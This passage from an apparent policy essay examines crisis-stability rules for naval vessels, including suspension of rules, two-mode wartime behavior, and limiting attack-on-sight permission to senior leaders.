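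The exception for nuclear weapons is sensible, given what is at stake. But it would leave only one rule in force during a suspension, and neither side could easily check whether the other was following it.

Announcing a suspension could also alarm a rival, just as switching modes could. Negotiators could require a day's notice so that the rival has time to ask why, though the rival could also use that day to strike. They would probably do better to limit each suspension to a named area and have it expire unless the government renews it. They could also exempt more rules from suspension, starting with those that put a force at little disadvantage in a fight, such as avoiding collisions with civilian ships and signaling a loss of control.

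### What can safely change

The two-mode approach works best when switching modes changes how a vessel fights but not the conditions under which it may start fighting. New radar patterns, random routes and different formations can make a vessel harder to beat without making it more likely to fire first. Armed forces already do something similar with war reserve modes. A navy could prepare such changes during a crisis while its vessels continued to fire only if fired upon.

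Permission to attack on sight is different from the vessel's other wartime behavior, because a rival has a reason to shoot first if it suspects the vessel has that permission. The owner should keep the permission separate, let only senior leaders grant it, and give it a time limit. A rival still couldn't verify that the owner had done this, but fewer of the owner's ordinary precautions would look like the start of an attack.

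Even then, much depends on how much the side that shoots first would gain. A rival can wait to see what a change of mode means if a surprise attack would sink a few patrol boats, but it may not wait if the attack could decide the war. Shugart describes the balance between the United States and China as closer to the second case, so two modes are least reliable in the region for which he wrote his rules.
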